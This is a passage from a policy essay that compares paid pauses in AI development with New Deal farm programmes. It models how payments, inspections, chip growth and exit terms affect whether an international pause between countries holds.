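Contract workers who write training examples and grade models' answers are probably the people affected by an AI pause who most resemble the sharecroppers. They would have little to do once training stopped, and they rarely own shares in the developer. Researchers could also lose their jobs, but most could find another employer fairly easily. A promise to keep workers "as far as possible" would protect them no better than the one in the cotton contract protected sharecroppers. The government could instead hold back part of each payment until the developer proved that it had kept its staff and contractors, and could pay dismissed workers directly.

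Customers might pay lower prices if the pause left chips free to serve them. But they would wait longer for better models, and some would suffer badly if the contract closed whole data centres. Suppliers would still receive rent on existing chips if the government covered it, but they would lose new orders. Paying chipmakers for those orders as well would make the programme much more expensive. The AAA's contracts did not compensate fertiliser dealers or cotton gins for lost trade.

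Smaller developers would face paperwork designed for the largest ones. Congress exempted farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat from the quotas that Filburn exceeded, and an AI limit could similarly exempt anyone with too few chips to matter. Taxpayers would have the least choice. The joint pause in the earlier example costs $14.4 billion a quarter, or roughly $110 per American household.

### Dead pigs and the charge of a bailout

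The farm programme's worst publicity came from destroying food. In the late summer of 1933 the AAA bought about six million young pigs and some 200,000 sows about to give birth, to keep them and their litters off the market. Many of the pigs were too small to process for meat, so packers turned them into grease and fertiliser. The government gave much of the edible pork to families on relief, but the public was furious that it had destroyed food while people went hungry. Secretary Wallace complained that his critics talked as if farmers raised pigs as pets. That October the government set up a corporation to distribute surplus food to the poor.

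Most of the anger was about waste, not the payments to farmers. Idle chips could provoke similar anger if hospitals or scientists were short of computing power. That is another reason to let the chips serve customers.

AI companies would also get less sympathy than Depression farmers. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the companies built their models on the work of millions of people without permission or payment, and that the public should reclaim the wealth. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counters that the Takings Clause protects AI companies from expropriation. That is a strong objection to seizing their property, but it does not mean taxpayers owe them money for a temporary limit.

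Farmers who grew too much wheat mainly hurt themselves and other farmers, whereas an AI developer endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Paying the developer to stop resembles paying a factory not to poison a river. Such payments could also encourage other companies to start dangerous projects so the government will pay them to stop.

Supporters of payment can reply that training a large model is legal, and that a pause imposes a cost on a few companies for everyone's benefit. Spreading that cost through taxes is fairer if the companies invested in good faith under existing law. This reply weakens as the danger becomes clearer, because a company that knowingly creates a serious risk has less claim to compensation for stopping.

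Payment could also win consent sooner. Wallace announced the cotton payments two months after Congress passed the farm act, in time to plough up part of the 1933 crop. A developer that expects compensation has less reason to lobby against a pause or fight it in court. But those who have to fund the payments may fight them instead, as the receivers of Hoosac Mills did.

The farm record also supports the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulators. Too many landowners sat on the committees that judged tenants' complaints. In AI, the largest developers would have the most influence over how the base is defined, which would determine how much each of them received. Representatives of employees, customers and smaller developers should therefore help set the terms, and the government should publish every payment.

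The government could still buy consent without making the pause profitable. It could refuse to pay for lost competitive position, which makes up almost two thirds of the bill in the earlier example. Most of that loss would disappear if every rival stopped too. It could also take shares in return for its money, so that taxpayers would benefit if the companies later prospered. If it paid only for chips ordered before the base date, nobody could profit by starting a dangerous project just to be paid to stop it.

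## How long a paid pause can last and how it ends

Even a payment that leaves the recipient no profit can be hard to stop. The American farm payments began as an emergency measure. In 1934 Secretary Wallace called having to destroy a growing crop "a shocking commentary on civilization" and said he could tolerate it only to clean up past imbalances. But Ericksen and Collins show in *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs* that farmers left at least 13 million acres idle under government programmes in every year from 1956 to 1973. In 1983 they idled 78 million acres.

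### Why farm payments lasted

The payments continued after they lost their legal basis. Fifty-four days after the Supreme Court struck down the original contracts in 1936, Congress authorised payments for soil conservation instead and gave them a new goal of raising farmers' incomes relative to other people's. Planting rose anyway, and surpluses returned in 1937. Bowers and colleagues report that Congress responded by voting a further $130 million for cotton growers who agreed to follow the 1938 programme.

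The government cut the payments when it wanted more grain. Idle land fell from 61.5 million acres in 1972 to under 3 million in 1974, and the planted area rose by 31 million. By 1978 the government was again paying farmers to idle land. After the large programme of 1983, idle land fell by 51 million acres in a single year and the planted area rose by 35 million. In both cases, more than half of the land apparently went straight back into crops.

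Farmers came to depend on the money. Bowers and colleagues estimate that the payments made up about a quarter of the rise in average cash farm income between 1932 and 1933–35. Later the payments also raised the price of land. If a programme adds $10 a year to what an acre earns, buyers who want a 5 percent return will pay up to $200 more for the acre. The seller keeps that gain, while the new owner earns only an ordinary return but would lose $200 if Congress ended the programme. In the extreme case of tobacco, land with the right to grow burley rented for $1,087 an acre in 1983, while ordinary Kentucky cropland averaged $58. Ericksen and Collins conclude that such programmes tend to continue because owners and whole communities fear the loss in land value.

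Seed and fertiliser dealers lost sales when land stood idle. In 1983 officials kept the programme but protected the dealers by limiting idle land to 45 percent of each county's base acreage.

An AI developer's investors could become just as dependent on the payments. In the earlier one-quarter example, the payment for idle chips alone equals 35 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and the company might sign new leases that rely on that income. Ending the payments would also be more dangerous for the government than it was in farming, where the risk was surplus wheat. A developer that still had the chips and owed rent on them would have a strong incentive to start training again.

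### A follower that learns from the leader

A pause that includes foreign rivals will also end if one of them decides to race. Gan's November 2026 model asks how long two governments could keep up a pause when either could secretly break it. The leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B, on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower's monthly progress is

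own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second part of the follower's progress is what it learns from the leader, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower's own research depends on compute, which doubles every six months, so by the square-root rule its research capacity doubles every year. At the start, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader.

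If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower learns less as the gap closes and has to cover the last stretch by itself. It needs 12 months to draw level. In a simplified version, where G is the gap at the start and a is the constant speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

An honest pause freezes G, but new chips keep arriving and raise a. After one year a has doubled, which cuts T from about 16 months to 11. After two years a has quadrupled, and T is 7 months. The full model, which also counts growth during the catch-up, gives 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The response window, the time a country has to act before a secret breach becomes decisive, therefore shrinks even though the visible lead stays the same.

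### What inspections must achieve

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept the inspections needed to deter cheating. Each values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, and they would split control equally in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs have the same structure as the cotton farmer's.

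| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections both countries race and get 1.0. With them, the game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. The follower accepts or refuses.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m.
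3. Each decides privately whether to pause or advance.
4. If inspectors discover one country cheating within the response window, the other can restart, and both get 1.0. If they do not, the cheat gets 3.2.

The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country does at least as well by complying if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

It is willing to join if

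27m ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, inspections can deter cheating and still cost little enough that both countries prefer the pause to racing. By month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0.

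### How much the dates depend on the inputs

The agreement lasts longer if it also commits both countries to the same safety research and inspectors verify that they do it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. The same reduction in the game raises the value of honest cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
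|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matching safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

At month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, too little time remains for a cheater to catch up, so the game no longer applies.

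These dates depend on borrowed and assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. Gan took some inputs from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project: the follower's lag and catch-up time, the 18-month run at full speed and that run's 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan then fitted the speed of the follower's own research and the rate at which it learns from the leader to match that example. The growth of compute, the square-root rule, the cost of monitoring and the leader's own 12-month window are assumptions, as are the values of survival and control, for which Gan says there is no evidence.

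The game's risks are also lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a completed 36-month pause does so only 2.3 percent of the time. With those figures, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, but cooperation still works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The 2.3 percent figure also assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

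For anyone who fears even a single breach, a more important weakness is that monitoring sufficient to deter cheating at the start has only a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 5 percent would take 0.25 findings a month and cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating. However, overtaking the paused leader may be less decisive than the game assumes. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first.

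The general result is more believable than the dates. If compute grows while capability stands still, a secret project started later will catch up faster, so inspections that were adequate at first will become inadequate.

### Adding a side payment

Gan's model has no side payments, but it can accommodate one. Suppose an outside fund pays each country an amount b for signing, in the same units as the other payoffs. A country is then willing to join if

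27m ≤ 2.5 − 1.0 + b

At month 24 the necessary monitoring costs 1.80, which is 0.30 more than a country gains from cooperating, so paying each country 0.30 would keep the agreement going. If the countries keep the money whatever they do next, the payment doesn't affect the temptation to cheat, because a country that cheats receives it too.

Money that a country forfeits if inspectors discover it cheating works better. It changes the condition for compliance to

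e^(−mw) × (2.2 + b) ≤ 1.5 + b

A payment of about 0.16 is then enough at month 24, roughly half as much as before.

The forfeit must apply only to the country that cheats. A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. If it would also lose a payment of more than 0.4 by restarting, it would prefer to wait and collect the money, and the threat of a restart would no longer deter cheating.

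Payments from Washington to American developers may reduce opposition at home, but they do not increase either government's gain from the agreement, because the money stays within one country. A transfer from one country to the other does not help in the main example either, because both gain 1.5 and the payer would become the first to refuse. It helps a little when the gains are unequal. For example, if the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, it gains 1.56 from cooperating and the follower gains 1.44. A transfer of 0.06 from the leader to the follower would make the gains equal and extend the agreement from month 10.8 to about month 12. LawAI's offer of chips to China would be a transfer of this kind, but chips would also shorten the catch-up time.

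Payments can postpone the end of such an agreement, but they can't stop the window from shrinking, so the price of keeping each country in keeps rising. With a window of three months, each country would need a payment of 1.95 to stay in, which is more than its whole gain from cooperation.

### Restarting with more chips

The same growth in compute reduces what a pause achieves even if nobody cheats. A farmer who leaves the programme can replant at most the land he idled, whereas a developer that kept taking chip deliveries during the pause restarts with more chips than it had before.

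The effect follows from Gan's equations. Suppose a pause begins at 0 on the capability scale, and the developer then resumes at full speed with all the chips that arrived during the pause. Without a pause, the developer would reach 1 after 18 months.

| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Time from 0 to 1 afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
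| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

On these assumptions, a three-month pause delays the most capable systems by only about five weeks. The joint pause in the earlier example would cost $14.4 billion for that delay. The three months would still be useful for safety research, and compute might grow more slowly if developers could not train on it. But progress after a long pause would be much faster than without one, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

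### Plan A's threat to destroy the chips

Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the best course it could devise for the world. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put almost all AI chips in data centres that each can inspect. They pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that before the pause the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capability together. During the pause, AI systems inside guarded data centres work on making more capable AI safe.

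Plan A deliberately lets compute keep growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons. Governments can guard chips, but better algorithms would leak to secret projects. Extra chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

The drawback is "dry tinder", the term Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses for chips that would make progress much faster if the deal collapsed. The post calculates that compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

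Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" if the deal breaks down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites after a breakdown, so each would destroy them as it left. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that each country would also hold kill switches for the other's new chips. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves in "cold storage". According to Forethought, these reserves would restore the pre-deal balance, with the United States holding 80 percent of the chips and China 8 percent.

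Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to discover a violation, and by then the cheat could have finished its intelligence explosion or copied the results elsewhere. The cheat might also defend its data centres or disable the kill switches. Above all, the other country might choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, and it would also discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own, along with the chip factories and much of the industry that depended on them. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures.

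The doubt about willingness is the most serious, and better inspections would not remove it. Gan's model depends on a similar threat, but in that model the honest country only has to restart its own research, which it may want to do anyway. Plan A requires it to sacrifice much of its economy while its rival is ahead. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to reliable AI systems, but governments seeking protection from AI would then have to trust it with bombing data centres.

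The co-author cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Spread evenly, that risk would be about 7 percent over one year and 19 percent over three. The same post warns that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off by using up political will and letting chips pile up, although its author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

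### Terms that limit the danger

A cap on new chips deals with the restart problem most directly. If a developer's compute does not grow during a three-month pause, the net delay is the full three months instead of about one. The cap should cover installed, ordered and rented chips, and the chipmaker must not be able to sell the same chips to a non-signer. Forethought would ban building new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. It argues that governments could easily add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them. The AI Futures Project's reasons for wanting more chips apply to a slowdown in which capability still advances, and are much weaker for a short pause that stops capability from advancing.

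If the chips have already arrived, the contract can return them to research in stages. The first stages must be very small, because under the square-root rule, returning a sixteenth of the chips restores a quarter of the speed. The contract should also measure each stage against the compute the developer had before the pause. If its stock has quadrupled in a year, returning a quarter of the new total gives it as much as it had before. Staged return slows the restart, but unlike a cap, it leaves the developer with extra chips it could use if it decided to break the rules.

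Tying renewal to safety findings would determine when the stages begin. The AI Futures Project sees a full pause as a stopgap until the government can again allow some training, first under looser limits such as compute floors and eventually under a cap on risk. For that cap, the government would use a weighted average of several assessors' risk estimates, so no single assessor could prolong or end the pause.

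An expiry date is useful but a weak safeguard. Every major farm act since 1949 has had one, and Congress has kept passing new acts as the old ones expired. A developer that profits from the pause would also have little reason to produce findings that end it. The payment should therefore fall at each renewal, while the limit stays in force by law so that developers cannot leave as the payments shrink.

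Farm programmes have treated early exit in very different ways, and the 1982 programme charged no damages to farmers who dropped out. Farmers enrolled 78 percent of the country's corn base that year, but only 29 percent ended up complying. Ericksen and Collins think farmers expected the high enrolment to raise prices, which gave each of them more reason to leave. Farmers outside the programme, including those who left, planted 9 percent more than their base. A developer would be tempted to leave a pause for the same reason once its rivals had paused.

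The rice programme of 1933 and 1934 was stricter. Mills held back 40 percent of each grower's price in a trust fund and released it only when he proved compliance. An AI contract should likewise hold back most of the money until the end, because a developer that has already spent it on rent may be unable to repay it. The contract should also require several months' notice before a developer leaves, with the chips disconnected until the notice expires, since repayment cannot undo a training run. But if inspectors confirm that a rival named in the contract has cheated, the honest developer should be free to restart at once and keep what it has earned.
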